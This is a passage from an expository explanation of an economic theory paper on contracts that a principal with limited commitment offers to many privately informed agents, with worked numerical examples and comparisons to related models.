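Because low-cost agents are indifferent about when to announce, the mechanism can assign them to cohorts of any size. Each agent follows a fixed plan without randomising, but plans differ between agents. The model takes the division into cohorts as given, so it doesn't explain why Ann announces first and Ben second. In a period when nobody is due to announce, the separating contracts can copy the pooling contracts.

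### What the principal must be willing to do

Agents will rely on the principal's promises only if keeping them is in its interest. Its profit from period t onwards, again as a per-period average, is

Π_t = (1 − δ) Σ_{τ≥t} δ^{τ−t} { (1 − R_τ − r_τ) [v(q^P_τ) − x^P_τ] + Σ_{s≤τ} r_s [v(q^S_τ(s)) − x^S_τ(s)] }.

The first part inside the braces is the profit from the pool, which in period τ contains all the high-cost agents and the low-cost agents who have not yet announced. The second part adds up the profit from the cohorts that have announced by then, each weighted by its size r_s.

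The non-reneging constraint compares this profit with what the principal could get by breaking its promises:

Π_t ≥ R_t π_L(q*_L) + (1 − R_t) π_H(q*_H) for all t.

After a breach, the principal takes the full surplus from the agents it already knows to have low costs, who have mass R_t. It will never learn anything more about the rest, so it treats them all as high-cost. Cheating one cohort provokes the same reaction as cheating all of them, so a principal that breaks any promise may as well break every promise. One inequality per period is therefore enough to ensure that the principal keeps its promises.

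In the running example, the right-hand side of the constraint is 1/3 + R_t/6. Nobody has announced in period 0, so the constraint only requires the mechanism to earn at least as much as permanent pooling. The value of a breach then rises with every cohort that announces.

The trade-off is easy to measure in the example because the quantities are 1/4 from agents who have announced and 1/9 from silent ones, whether or not the principal keeps its word. If the principal breaks its promises, it saves the rent it still owes to earlier cohorts but loses what it would gain from agents who have yet to announce. Each of these agents will bring the principal an average of 1/2 − 1/9 = 7/18 per period after announcing, compared with 1/3 if the agent stays silent, a gain of 1/18.

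Once the scheme has run for a dozen periods, the rent owed to earlier cohorts is about 0.70 r_t, where r_t is the size of the cohort due to announce in the current period. The gain from current and future announcements is about 0.81 r_t. Both shrink by 2 percent each period along with the cohorts, so the gain always exceeds the rent owed. In the first dozen periods, fewer earlier cohorts are owed rent, so keeping promises is even more attractive.

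Suppose that 5 percent of the silent low-cost agents announced each period instead of 2 percent. The cohorts would shrink faster, so the principal could expect fewer future announcements for each agent it still had to pay. The gain would be only about 0.57 r_t, while the debt would grow to 0.81 r_t, and from period 6 on the principal would do better to break its promises. Low-cost agents would foresee this and stay silent from the start. If all of them were due to announce in period 0, the scheme would break down even sooner, because by period 1 the principal would still owe payments but have nothing left to learn.

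The trade-off arises because agents remain in the mechanism after announcing their types. Ekmekci and colleagues contrast this with a 1989 model by Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere, in which a patient seller of a durable good faces a continuum of buyers and can earn close to the monopoly profit by lowering its price slowly. In that model, buyers reveal their types by buying and then leave the market immediately, so the seller has no promises to keep to them and cannot exploit what they disclosed.

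### The principal's problem

A mechanism is implementable if it satisfies all five constraints: non-reneging, incentive compatibility for each type, and participation for each type. The principal remains free to break its promises, but an implementable mechanism never gives it a reason to. Among these mechanisms, it looks for the one with the highest profit measured from period 0:

maximise Π_0 by choosing all the pooling contracts, all the separating contracts and the size r_t of every cohort, subject to the five constraints.

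Ekmekci and colleagues prove that an optimal mechanism exists. This needed proof because the search is over infinitely many numbers, and profit could have approached a limit that no mechanism reaches.

If no implementable mechanism beats permanent pooling, then pooling is optimal. Otherwise, there is a sequence of implementable mechanisms whose profits approach the upper limit. All the numbers in these mechanisms lie within fixed bounds, with quantities between 0 and q̄, cohort sizes between 0 and 1, and payments that never need to exceed C_H(q̄), the high type's cost of producing the maximum quantity.

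Because of these bounds, we can choose a subsequence in which every contract and every cohort size converges. Profits converge too, since discounting gives the distant future very little weight. The constraints are weak inequalities, so they still hold in the limit. The limiting mechanism is therefore implementable and earns the highest possible profit.

The theorem does not determine whether the optimum involves any announcements. Permanent pooling, which has no cohorts or debts, satisfies all the constraints and is optimal for some costs and output values. In the running example, the scheme with Ann and Ben earns about 0.341 per agent against 0.333 from pooling, so at δ = 0.95 the best mechanism must include some announcements. The gain is modest compared with the 0.375 available under full commitment. Much of the shortfall arises because announcements are slow, and a low-cost agent produces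 1/9 instead of 1/4 until its turn comes.

The optimum is also only the best among sequential revelation mechanisms, and some other kind of scheme might earn more.

### After a broken promise

The non-reneging constraint assumes that every agent sees when the principal breaks a promise, and that low-cost agents who have not yet disclosed their cost then never do. A real principal may be able to cheat some agents quietly, but Ekmekci and colleagues argue that workers talk and complain to one another, especially when a manager mistreats them. A worker who sees colleagues lose what the manager promised them will expect the same treatment after disclosing a low cost.

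No reaction to a breach could hurt the principal more. After a breach, the principal can still offer (q*_L, C_L(q*_L) + ε) to each agent who has announced and (q*_H, C_H(q*_H) + ε) to each silent one, where ε is a tiny bonus. Every agent accepts, whatever they think of the principal, because they gain at least ε by accepting and leave with zero if they refuse. The principal can therefore always secure a profit as close as it likes to R_t π_L(q*_L) + (1 − R_t) π_H(q*_H).

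It remains to show that the agents can limit the principal to that amount. A threat to stay silent is weak if low-cost agents would abandon it as soon as the principal made an attractive offer. In an appendix, Ekmekci and colleagues construct an equilibrium for the periods after a breach in which nobody wants to depart from the threatened behaviour. In each period, the principal can offer each agent a separate menu of contracts, of any finite length, and the agent picks one or leaves for good.

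In every period of this equilibrium, the principal offers only (q*_L, C_L(q*_L)) to agents who have announced and only (q*_H, C_H(q*_H)) to silent ones. Agents who have announced and silent high-cost agents take whichever contract on their list pays them most in the current period, provided it covers their cost. A silent low-cost agent makes the same choice as a high-cost agent would from the same list. If every contract on the list would lose a high-cost agent money, the low-cost agent takes the best contract that covers its own cost.

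If a silent agent chooses anything other than the contract a high-cost agent would pick, the principal concludes that the agent's cost is low. From the next period on, the principal offers that agent only enough to cover a low cost.

High-cost agents and low-cost agents who have already announced expect no rent in any later period, so maximising today's payoff is optimal for them. Low-cost agents who have stayed silent must also consider the second, more generous contract that the principal may offer to tempt them.

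Let (q′, x′) be the contract that a high-cost agent would pick, and (q, x) the one meant to tempt low-cost agents. Since the high-cost agent prefers (q′, x′), it must be true that x − C_H(q) ≤ x′ − C_H(q′). A low-cost agent who takes the tempting contract therefore gains at most ΔC(q) − ΔC(q′) today, which cannot exceed ΔC(q̄). In exchange, it gives up a rent of ΔC(q*_H) in every later period. It resists if

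[δ/(1 − δ)] ΔC(q*_H) > ΔC(q̄).

In the running example, this holds when δ is above 0.9, the same condition under which a principal dealing with one agent could not separate the types. The ratchet effect that kept the single agent silent also makes the threat of silence credible here.

At δ = 0.95, suppose the principal adds the contract (1/4, 0.74) to the list beside (1/9, 1/3). A high-cost agent would lose 0.01 by taking the new contract, so it stays with the old one. A low-cost agent would earn 0.24 instead of 0.11, a gain of 0.13, but would give up future rent worth 2.11, so it also stays with the old one. If the principal raised the pay enough to attract low-cost agents, high-cost agents would choose the new contract too, and the principal would pay more without learning the agent's type.

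Low-cost agents who have stayed silent also lose nothing by carrying out the punishment. In the example, they earn 1/9 per period in the pool after a breach, the same as they would have averaged by announcing. The only agents who lose are those who had already announced and were still owed rent.

The principal, for its part, can separate the silent agents only by offering terms that no high-cost agent would accept. High-cost agents would then leave, and the principal would keep only the low-cost ones. Writing ξ_t for the share of low-cost agents among those still silent, this would earn it at most ξ_t π_L(q*_L) per silent agent, while treating all of them as high-cost earns π_H(q*_H). The principal prefers not to try it as long as

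ξ_t π_L(q*_L) < π_H(q*_H).

This step requires the assumption that α_0 is below π_H(q*_H)/π_L(q*_L), which is two thirds in the example. Announcements only remove low-cost agents from the pool, so ξ_t never rises above α_0. If the inequality holds in period 0, it therefore holds in every later period.

If four fifths of the agents had low costs, the punishment would be weaker. The principal could break its promises, offer silent agents slightly more than the efficient low-cost contract pays, and let the high-cost ones leave, earning almost 0.4 per silent agent. The right-hand side of the non-reneging constraint would then be lower than what the principal could get from a breach. The same threshold separates the two outcomes that Gerardi and Maestri find with one agent.

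Ekmekci and colleagues can extend their results to shares slightly above the threshold. The problem can also become simple again at very high shares, because a principal with full commitment may prefer to employ only low-cost agents and pay them no rent. It would then have no promise to break, so limited commitment would not lower its payoff. The running example has no such region, since its principal would always want a little output from high-cost agents. The best mechanism is still unknown for most shares between these two regions.

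## What do the best contracts look like before and after an agent announces?

The scheme that Ann and Ben work under satisfies every constraint, but the principal can do better. Theorem 2 of Ekmekci and colleagues describes what the most profitable sequential revelation mechanism must look like. It assumes that some mechanism with announcements earns more than permanent pooling, which depends on costs and output values. It also assumes that the discount factor exceeds a threshold, which the proof shows exists but does not compute. In the running example, the threshold is above 0.9, the level beyond which no single payment can separate the types.

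Every optimal mechanism then has four properties:

- Some low-cost agents announce in every period, and every low-cost agent announces at some date.
- An announcer's workload and pay start high and then fall.
- An announcer earns rent for a finite number of periods and none afterwards.
- Silent agents produce less than q*_H, and their quantity approaches q*_H in the long run.

Several mechanisms may be optimal for the same costs and values, and the theorem covers all of them. It rests on four lemmas, which Ekmekci and colleagues prove mostly by showing that if a mechanism lacked one of the properties, a slight change to the contracts or the cohorts would raise profit without violating a constraint.

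### Bringing announcements forward

One important change of this kind is possible when the non-reneging constraint is slack in some period, meaning that the principal does strictly better by keeping its promises than by breaking them. The principal can then have a few agents who were due to announce in that period announce one period earlier.

In the running example, if an agent announces one period earlier, surplus in that period rises by at least 1/18, because the agent produces 1/4 instead of at most 1/9. The agent is indifferent about when it announces, so it needs no extra rent and the principal keeps the whole gain. The principal is then more tempted to breach at the start of the next period, when it knows of more low-cost agents and expects fewer new announcements. But if only a few agents announce earlier, the principal still honors the contracts, because its incentive to do so was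 stronger than necessary.

The mechanism allows only one sequence of separating contracts per date, so agents who move to an earlier period must get the same terms as those already due to announce then. The principal can give both groups a weighted average of the two streams of rent. This costs the principal no more than paying the two streams separately, because the cost of providing rent in a period rises at least in proportion to the amount.

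In every period from period 1 onwards, the principal in an optimal mechanism therefore earns exactly as much by keeping its promises as by breaking them. Making the principal strictly prefer to keep them would require delaying some announcements, which would slightly reduce its earnings. Period 0 is different because nobody can announce any earlier. The principal has made no promises by then, and it strictly prefers the mechanism to permanent pooling.

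### Paying rent early

In an optimal mechanism, the principal pays rent to an announcer as early as it can. The announcer cares only about the discounted total of its rents, but timing matters to the principal because only today's payment is binding. Suppose the principal delays part of a payment it could make now and pays it next period with interest. Paying that part now instead would leave both sides with the same discounted totals, but the principal would owe less at the start of the next period and have less to gain from a breach. This lets the principal bring announcements forward.

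High-cost agents limit how early the principal can pay. A high-cost agent must not be able to profit by announcing falsely and then quitting, so the running total of its payments minus its costs can never rise above zero. This rule still lets the principal underpay at first and catch up later. For example, if the announcer produces 1/3 in each of two periods, the work costs a high-cost agent 1 each time, and δ = 0.95, then payments of 0.90 and 1.105 would leave that agent with nothing overall. Payments of 1 and 1 have the same discounted total, but the principal owes 0.105 less after the first period. When the principal pays as early as the rule allows, the running total stays at zero, so each payment equals C_H(q), what the task would cost a high-cost agent. A low-cost announcer keeps the difference, ΔC(q).

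Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, describe the same temptation in a contract between one buyer and one seller, whose cost is private and persistent. A high-cost seller may want to trade large volumes at high prices at first and then breach the contract.

Lemma 1 states the result exactly. For agents who announce in period t, there is a whole number s ≥ 1 and a fraction β, above 0 and at most 1, such that

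x^S_τ(t) = C_H(q^S_τ(t)) for t ≤ τ < t + s,

x^S_τ(t) = C_L(q^S_τ(t)) + β ΔC(q^S_τ(t)) for τ = t + s,

x^S_τ(t) = C_L(q^S_τ(t)) for τ > t + s.

The first s + 1 periods make up the reward phase, in which the announcer earns rent. Ekmekci and colleagues also call them debt periods, because the principal still owes the agent something. The fraction β adjusts the last instalment to the right amount. In the exploitation phase that follows, each payment covers only the low cost, so the agent earns no further rent.

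The reward phase lasts at least two periods because a single payment is too small. In the example, one period can deliver a rent of at most 1. If the pooling quantity is 1/9, a low-cost agent that stays silent forever collects 2.22 in present value at δ = 0.95 and 11.1 at δ = 0.99. The principal could reduce these totals by asking silent agents for less, but with very patient parties it would have to cut the pooling quantity almost to zero before one payment sufficed. Its profit would then come almost entirely from low-cost agents and could not exceed about α_0 π_L(q*_L), or 0.25 in the example. The principal would not do this because it can always secure 0.333. The same argument shows that the reward phase exceeds any given number of periods once the parties are patient enough.

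In other models of promises without enforcement, the agent's best terms come late. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002), the principal can commit to the current agreement, but the agent can renege on it. After a finite number of dates, every efficient sequence of agreements reaches the efficient, self-enforcing continuation that is best for the agent. Good terms ahead give the agent a reason to keep its word. In a sequential revelation mechanism, the principal is the one who might renege, and its terms with each announcer likewise improve over time.

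### Why announcements never stop

The optimal mechanism reveals information gradually, with some announcements in every period, and every low-cost agent eventually announces (Lemma 2).

In the example with δ above 0.9, announcements cannot end at any date. If they did, the principal would have nothing more to learn and would stop paying rent at once. Agents in the last cohort would foresee this and demand their whole rent in the period in which they announced. The two incentive constraints rule out such a payment, as they did for a single agent.

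A gap in the middle is impossible for another reason. Suppose some agents announce in period 4 and others in period 6, but none in period 5. The principal still owes rent to the period-4 cohort in period 5. If it intended to break its promises, it would do so at the start of period 5, because waiting until period 6 would mean paying that rent without learning anything. Breaking them is therefore strictly less tempting in period 6. Since the principal is willing to keep its promises in period 5, it strictly prefers to keep them in period 6, so it can raise profit by moving some of the period-6 cohort to period 5.

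The mechanism cannot start with a few periods in which nobody announces either. Until somebody announces, the principal earns at most π_H(q*_H) per period. If the principal earns more than that from the mechanism as a whole, the part that begins with the first announcement must yield even more, so the principal would do better to start there.

Every low-cost agent eventually announces. If only four fifths of them ever did, the principal could make every cohort a quarter larger without changing any contracts. The agents' constraints would still hold because they depend only on the contracts.

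In the non-reneging constraint, the rent the principal owes and the value of the information it expects would both grow by a quarter. The only other cost of keeping promises is that silent agents produce less than the principal would ask of them after a breach. That cost would not grow, since the pool would be smaller, so the constraint would still hold. Profit would rise. The mechanism earns more than π_H(q*_H) per agent overall, and an agent who stays silent forever brings in less than that, so announcers must bring in more on average.

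Each low-cost agent thus announces at some finite date, but there is no date by which all of them have done so.

### The contract for silent agents

Under Lemma 3, the pooling contract pays exactly C_H(q^P_t), so high-cost agents get a payoff of zero in every period. If they expected a positive payoff in period 0, the principal could cut everyone's first payment slightly. The principal could also hold their total payoff to zero by underpaying them at first and overpaying them later. But shifting that pay to earlier periods would again create slack in the constraints, as it does for announcers.

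A silent low-cost agent therefore earns ΔC(q^P_t) in period t. This also determines what announcers receive, because each could have stayed silent. Lowering q^P_t makes silence less attractive and reduces the rent paid to everyone who announces. As in the one-period menu, a small cut below q*_H always benefits the principal, so q^P_t is below q*_H in every period.

With full commitment, the principal in the example would hold high-cost agents at 1/16 forever. With limited commitment it cannot, because it could gain 1/48 per silent agent per period by breaking its promises and raising the quantity to 1/9 at once. Half of all agents have high costs and never leave the pool, so the principal forgoes at least 1/96 by holding the quantity at 1/16 for one more period. At δ = 0.95, this is about 0.0005 as a per-period average.

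In return, the principal learns the types of the agents who announce in that period. Each of them is worth at most δ/6, or 0.158, to a principal that waits one period and then exploits them. So at least 0.3 percent of all agents would have to announce in every period in which the quantity stays at 1/16, and the low-cost agents would run out after about 150 such periods. A similar calculation applies to any fixed quantity below 1/9, so the pooling quantity must approach 1/9 as the cohorts shrink.

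Ekmekci and colleagues prove that the pooling quantity is always below q*_H and converges to q*_H. Theorem 2 does not establish that the quantity rises in every period. A steady rise appears only in their figure, where the quantity and the payment both climb gradually for the same costs and output values as in the running example.

### The workload of an announcer

An announcer's quantity falls from each debt period to the next (Lemma 4). It is above q*_L in every debt period except the last, when it may equal q*_L, and it stays at q*_L throughout the exploitation phase.

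If an announcer's quantity were ever below q*_L, the principal could raise it and increase the payment by exactly the low type's extra cost. A low-cost announcer would be no worse off, and the surplus would grow. A high-cost agent that had lied about its type would lose, because its extra cost would exceed the extra pay. In the exploitation phase, any quantity other than q*_L wastes surplus. Moving to q*_L does not affect high-cost agents, because a false announcer would already have quit.

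During the reward phase, a larger task lets the principal pay more without attracting high-cost agents. Surplus is flat at q*_L, so a slightly larger task barely reduces it, while the cap on rent rises by the full change in ΔC. This upward distortion is consistent with the engineer Dupuit's suspicion that railway companies made first class too luxurious, which the one-period model did not support. With limited commitment, the contract for low-cost agents is also distorted upwards, but the purpose is to pay rent sooner rather than to deter high-cost agents.

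The distortion becomes more expensive as it grows. In the example, if an announcer receives a rent of χ in some period, the principal earns

1/2 − χ if χ is at most 1/4, and 2√χ − 3χ if χ is larger.

Each unit of rent up to 1/4 costs the principal one unit of profit, because the announcer can produce the efficient quantity. To pay a higher rent, the principal has to raise the quantity above the efficient level. A further unit of rent then costs about 1.27 units of profit at a rent of 1/3, and 2 at a rent of 1.

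The principal is most willing to bear this extra cost right after the announcement, because rent that it pays in the first period never becomes a debt. If it instead defers the rent until the fifth period, the debt adds to its temptation to renege at the start of periods two through five.

Suppose instead that the quantity were 1/3 in two successive debt periods. The principal could raise the first by 0.01 and lower the second by 0.0105, keeping payments equal to the high type's cost. At δ = 0.95, the announcer's discounted rent would not change. The principal would lose about 0.0003 because the quantities would be unequal, but its debt at the start of the second period would fall by 0.0105. For a small enough shift, the loss is negligible compared with the fall in debt, and the principal can use the slack to bring announcements forward. If the quantity rose from one debt period to the next,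 the same shift would also raise the surplus by bringing the two quantities closer together.

This last step assumes that the cost gap ΔC is concave. If the cost gap grew faster and faster with quantity, one large task could deliver rent more cheaply than two medium ones, so evening out the quantities might not help. Ekmekci and colleagues report that without this assumption the quantities still decline as δ approaches 1, but only in a probabilistic sense.

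### How long the rewards last

As a numerical example of the reward phase, suppose that the principal asks every announcer for a constant quantity of 1/3 until it has paid the full rent, and keeps the pooling contract at (1/9, 1/3). This is a simplification, because in an optimal mechanism the announcers' quantity would fall over the reward phase and the pooling quantity would start below 1/9. The example also gives all cohorts the same terms, which is less of a restriction because Ekmekci and colleagues find that the four properties still hold when the mechanism must treat every cohort alike.

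Producing 1/3 costs a low-cost agent 2/3 and a high-cost agent 1. The principal can therefore pay 1, which gives the announcer a rent of 1/3 per period. By staying silent forever it would have earned 1/9 per period. The reward phase must last long enough for the larger rent over T periods to match the smaller rent over all time:

(1 − δ^T) ΔC(1/3) = ΔC(1/9), so that δ^T = 2/3.

This gives T = 7.9 at δ = 0.95 and T = 40.3 at δ = 0.99. The announcer therefore earns rent for 8 periods in the first case and 41 in the second, with a smaller instalment in the last period. Afterwards it produces 1/4 for a payment of 1/2, which just covers its cost. At δ = 0.95, its career looks like this:

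| Period | Quantity | Payment | Cost to the agent | Rent | Rent owed at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any period before announcing | 1/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | none |
| 1st, in which it announces | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.22 |
| 2nd | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.99 |
| 5th | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.21 |
| 8th | 1/3 | 0.97 | 2/3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9th and later | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

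(The last column is discounted to the start of the period in question. For the first period it shows the total that the agent expects from announcing.)

The principal pays the same price per unit before and just after the announcement. A silent agent receives 1/3 for producing 1/9, and an announcer receives 1 for producing 1/3, so both get 3 per unit. The announcer gains because each unit costs it only 2 to produce, and it can now sell three times as many at a price of 3. When the reward phase ends, the price drops to 2.

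A larger reward quantity shortens the reward phase but wastes more surplus while it lasts:

| Reward quantity | Payment | Rent per period | Surplus lost per period | Length at δ = 0.95 | Length at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 12 periods | 59 periods |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.012 | 8 periods | 41 periods |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.086 | 5 periods | 26 periods |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 3 periods | 12 periods |

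The first row shows the scheme Ann and Ben worked under. Raising the quantity from 1/4 to 1/3 shortens the reward phase by a third at δ = 0.95 and loses only 0.012 of surplus per period. At the maximum quantity of 1, the output is worth no more than it costs a low-cost agent to produce, so the reward phase generates no surplus.

### How many agents announce at once

The principal's indifference also determines how fast agents can announce. Suppose that, at δ = 0.95 and with the simplified contracts, the principal delays breaking its promises from the start of period t to the start of period t + 1. It must then give earlier cohorts this period's rent, which lowers its payoff by about 0.017 for each agent still in the reward phase. In exchange, it learns the types of the r_t agents who announce in period t, which raises its payoff by about 0.149 per agent, net of their first reward. The principal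 is therefore indifferent when each new cohort is about 12 percent as large as the group of earlier announcers still earning rent.

No such group exists in period 0, so the size of the first cohort does not depend on earlier announcements. But a larger first cohort creates more debt and requires larger cohorts afterwards, and all the cohorts together cannot exceed the low-cost half of the agents. When every low-cost agent eventually announces, about 20 percent of them do so in the first cohort and about 2 percent in the next. The cohorts then grow to about 4 percent by period 7, as the principal takes on new debts before it has finished rewarding the first cohort. They start to shrink once the first cohort's reward phase is over. Half of the low-cost agents have announced by the end of period 10.

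This version earns the principal 0.348 per agent, compared with 0.341 when 2 percent of the remaining low-cost agents announced each period and 0.333 under permanent pooling. Its gain over permanent pooling is a little over a third of the 0.042 gain from full commitment. An optimal mechanism would earn at least as much, since it could also vary the reward quantity and lower the pooling quantity.

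From period 1 onwards, the principal earns the same whether it keeps its promises or breaks them. Its profit at the start is therefore the same as if it ran the mechanism for one period, then took the full surplus from the first cohort and treated everyone else as high-cost. The gain over permanent pooling is the size of the first cohort, 0.101, times the value of each member, 0.149, or about 0.015.

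Only the first cohort enters this calculation in an optimal mechanism as well, although the distortion of the first pooling contract slightly reduces the gain. The later cohorts still matter, because the threat of losing their announcements makes the principal's promise to the first cohort credible.

### A career that rises and then falls

Under Theorem 2, a low-cost agent at first does the same modest job as everyone else. When it announces, its workload and pay both jump, which Ekmekci and colleagues compare to a major promotion. Both then decline during the reward phase until the pay only just makes the job worth keeping. In the simplified example, pay goes from 1/3 to 1 and then down to 1/2, while output goes from 1/9 to 1/3 and then down to 1/4, so each follows an inverted U over time. The agent ends up with more work and more pay than it had in the pool, but it no longer earns the rent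 it received there.

A high-cost agent's pay and workload stay relatively low throughout, with no such peak. In the plotted example, they rise gradually as the pooling quantity approaches 1/9.

With full commitment, each type would keep the same contract in every period, so neither career would have this shape. A low-cost agent's pay falls because the principal can credibly promise rent only for a limited time. The fall doesn't reflect declining ability or effort, since the agent's type never changes.

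Ekmekci and colleagues see signs of the pattern in some lines of work where employers often renegotiate contracts, but they caution against taking the prediction literally. Among other things, the model leaves out that people usually become more productive with experience, which pushes pay and responsibility upwards. If that effect is strong enough, pay may never fall, and may instead rise sharply after the employer discovers a worker's ability and then level off. They say this happens with corporate executives and partners in law and consulting firms. Pay can level off while productivity rises only if something else holds it down, and the model offers just one possible explanation for what that is.

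## Does it work with few agents, or when broken promises go unseen?

A principal keeps its promises to agents who have already announced their types because it wants other agents to announce theirs later. This works only if some agents always have something left to disclose, and if they would hear of a breach and respond by staying silent.

### When the agents run out

Suppose the principal deals with a fixed group of a hundred agents. Each announcement leaves one fewer agent who can announce, so there must be a last one. Like a last cohort in a continuum, the last agent to announce would want its whole rent at once. No contract can deliver that in the running example when δ is above 0.9, so the agent stays silent. The previous announcement then becomes the last and is ruled out for the same reason, and so on back to the first. Ekmekci and colleagues conclude that with a fixed, finite group,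 pooling is the only equilibrium outcome once the parties are patient enough.

A larger finite group does not help, because every step of the argument relies on the same inequality. The argument does not apply to a continuum of agents, because its cohorts can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. Ekmekci and colleagues compare this difference to the one between finitely and infinitely repeated games, since cooperation in a finitely repeated game can unravel from the known final round.

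If each silent low-cost agent randomises, announcing with a small probability in each period, no period is certain to be the last. But a hundred agents can make at most a hundred announcements, so the expected number still to come must eventually become very small. The amount the principal owes an individual who announces does not shrink with it. In a continuum, halving the size of a cohort halves what the principal owes it, but an individual who announces expects a full rent, however unlikely the announcement was.

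In the running example at δ = 0.95, a low-cost agent that can earn 1/9 per period in the pool needs a total rent of 2.22 to announce. Even if it earns a rent of 1 by producing the maximum quantity in its first period, the principal still owes it 1.29 at the start of the next period. Learning another agent's type is worth at most 1/6 per period, or 3.33 in total, so the principal will pay this one debt only if it expects nearly 0.4 further announcements. Once it expects fewer, it exploits everyone who has announced, and agents who foresee this do not announce.

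Ekmekci and colleagues regard this as a technical prediction. They believe the mechanism's main forces remain wherever a principal needs new information indefinitely, whether because markets change, new technologies arrive or new workers join. Their formal model has permanent types, so it directly covers only the arrival of new workers.

### When new agents arrive

In a variation on the model, agents leave at a constant rate λ and new ones replace them, so the principal never runs out of undisclosed types even with finitely many agents at a time. Disclosure is possible whenever it would be with a continuum of agents, which is when the principal gains more from learning a type than it loses by rewarding the agent for it. Ekmekci and colleagues report that fast enough turnover can make disclosure possible even when this condition fails.

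Turnover among agents makes breaking promises less profitable. A principal that does so can exploit the low-cost agents it already knows about, but they soon leave, and the newcomers who replace them will never tell it anything.

If the low cost is 2.5 instead of 2, a very patient principal gains only 0.067 per period from learning that an agent's cost is low. Rewarding the agent for announcing would cost it about 0.08 per period on average, so with a fixed population it would do best to learn nothing. Now suppose that a share λ of agents leaves after each period, regardless of type, and that half of the newcomers have low costs. On arrival, each newcomer chooses from the best one-period menu, which is (0.160, 0.441) for low-cost agents and (0.082, 0.245) for high-cost ones. The principal promises to renew the chosen contract for as long as the agent stays.

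This earns the principal 0.343 per agent, compared with 0.333 from pooling. If it breaks its promises, it earns 0.4 from each low-cost agent it knows about and 0.333 from everyone else. At δ = 0.99, the average payoffs are:

| Agents replaced each period | Keeping promises | Breaking promises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.367 |
| 1% | 0.343 | 0.350 |
| 2% | 0.343 | 0.344 |
| 3% | 0.343 | 0.341 |
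| 5% | 0.343 | 0.339 |

At 3 percent turnover, the principal prefers to keep its promises. It never needs an exploitation phase, because agents leave before it owes them enough to be tempted to break those promises.

Very fast turnover causes a different problem, because an agent who expects to leave soon has little future rent to protect. Even a principal that has broken its promises could then buy the agent's information with a single payment. At 5 percent turnover, an agent's effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, still above the 0.9 needed to make the threat of silence credible. At 10 percent it is 0.89, and the threat is no longer credible in its original form. Newcomers also have to be told how the principal treated their predecessors, since they did not see it themselves.

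### When some agents never hear of a breach

Ekmekci and colleagues assume that every agent sees every breach. They do not work out what happens if some agents miss one, but the running example gives an idea. Suppose that the parties are very patient, that cohorts are nearly constant in size, and that announcers produce 1/3 until the principal has paid their full rent. By delaying a breach for one period, the principal gains 0.167, as a per-period average, from the extra information for each agent who announces in that period. It also loses 0.140 in rent and distorted output for the agents who announced earlier. (For each new announcer, about 0.405/(1 − δ) earlier ones are still in the reward phase, and each of them costs the principal 0.345 in that period.)

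Now suppose that only a fraction f of future announcers would ever learn of a breach. The others would keep announcing, and the principal could exploit them from their second period onwards. By breaching now, it therefore loses only a fraction f of this period's announcements. Waiting gains it 0.167f and still loses it 0.140, so it keeps its promises only if f is above about 0.84.

Many mechanisms tolerate fewer missed breaches than this. In the scheme with Ann and Ben, where δ is 0.95 and each cohort is 2 percent smaller than the one before, waiting gains 0.154 per new announcer and loses 0.147, so f must be above 0.95. The best mechanism under full visibility tolerates none, because from period 1 onwards the principal is exactly indifferent between keeping and breaking its promises. If a few agents might miss a breach, the principal has to schedule fewer early announcements to restore its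 incentive to keep its word.

Agents also need to know what the principal promised. In the simplified contracts of the running example, an announcer's pay eventually falls from 1 to 1/2, as promised. A colleague who sees only the fall cannot tell whether the principal kept its promise or broke it.

### Promises to a whole workforce

Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, studies another way that having many workers can discipline an employer. A firm can see how well its workers perform but cannot write performance into an enforceable contract, so it promises bonuses that it is free to withhold. Under a multilateral contract, all the workers stop cooperating if the firm cheats any of them, whereas under what Levin calls bilateral contracts, only the cheated workers do.

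A bilateral contract holds only if the future surplus from each worker is at least as large as that worker's present cost of effort. For a multilateral contract, the firm needs only to satisfy the sum of these conditions:

[δ/(1 − δ)] [s(e) − s(∅)] ≥ Σ c_i(e_i),

where s(e) is the surplus per period when workers perform as agreed, s(∅) is the surplus when the firm employs nobody, and c_i(e_i) is worker i's cost of effort. Suppose one worker's future surplus is worth 10 and the effort costs 4, while another's is worth 3 and the effort costs 5. The firm cannot make a credible promise to the second worker alone. It can make one to both together, because 13 exceeds 9.

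As in a sequential revelation mechanism, workers must see how the firm treats their colleagues and take a breach as a warning about their own prospects. Levin suggests that firms can support a multilateral contract by encouraging employees to mix. Levin's example of the opposite is Microsoft, which barred its long-term temporary workers from its social clubs and did not invite them to its annual picnic. A union might help workers respond together, but Levin finds that giving employees more bargaining power can weaken a multilateral contract, because the firm then keeps less of the future surplus and has less to lose by breaking its word.

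Having many agents helps for different reasons in the two models. If Levin's workers were identical and independent, and the firm saw their performance perfectly, adding up their conditions would only repeat the same condition many times, so a group promise would achieve no more than separate ones. In a sequential revelation mechanism, having many agents helps even though those with the same cost are identical, because some have yet to disclose what they know.

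When the future matters enough, Levin's firm can achieve the best possible performance even with bilateral contracts, because each worker can withhold effort in every later period. This is also why Levin's model works with a fixed, finite workforce. By contrast, an agent can disclose its type only once, and greater patience makes disclosure harder when the principal has no other agents.

Levin also identifies a drawback of collective punishment. Suppose falling demand forces the firm to lay off one worker, and the others cannot tell whether the layoff was necessary. If they always accepted the firm's explanation, it could cheat and blame demand. They must sometimes quit even when the firm is honest, so the firm may do better with separate promises to different groups. This problem does not arise in Ekmekci and colleagues' model, which has no shocks that could give the principal an honest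 reason to change a contract. A real employer with such a reason could lose future announcements without having cheated anyone.

### Would agents really stay silent?

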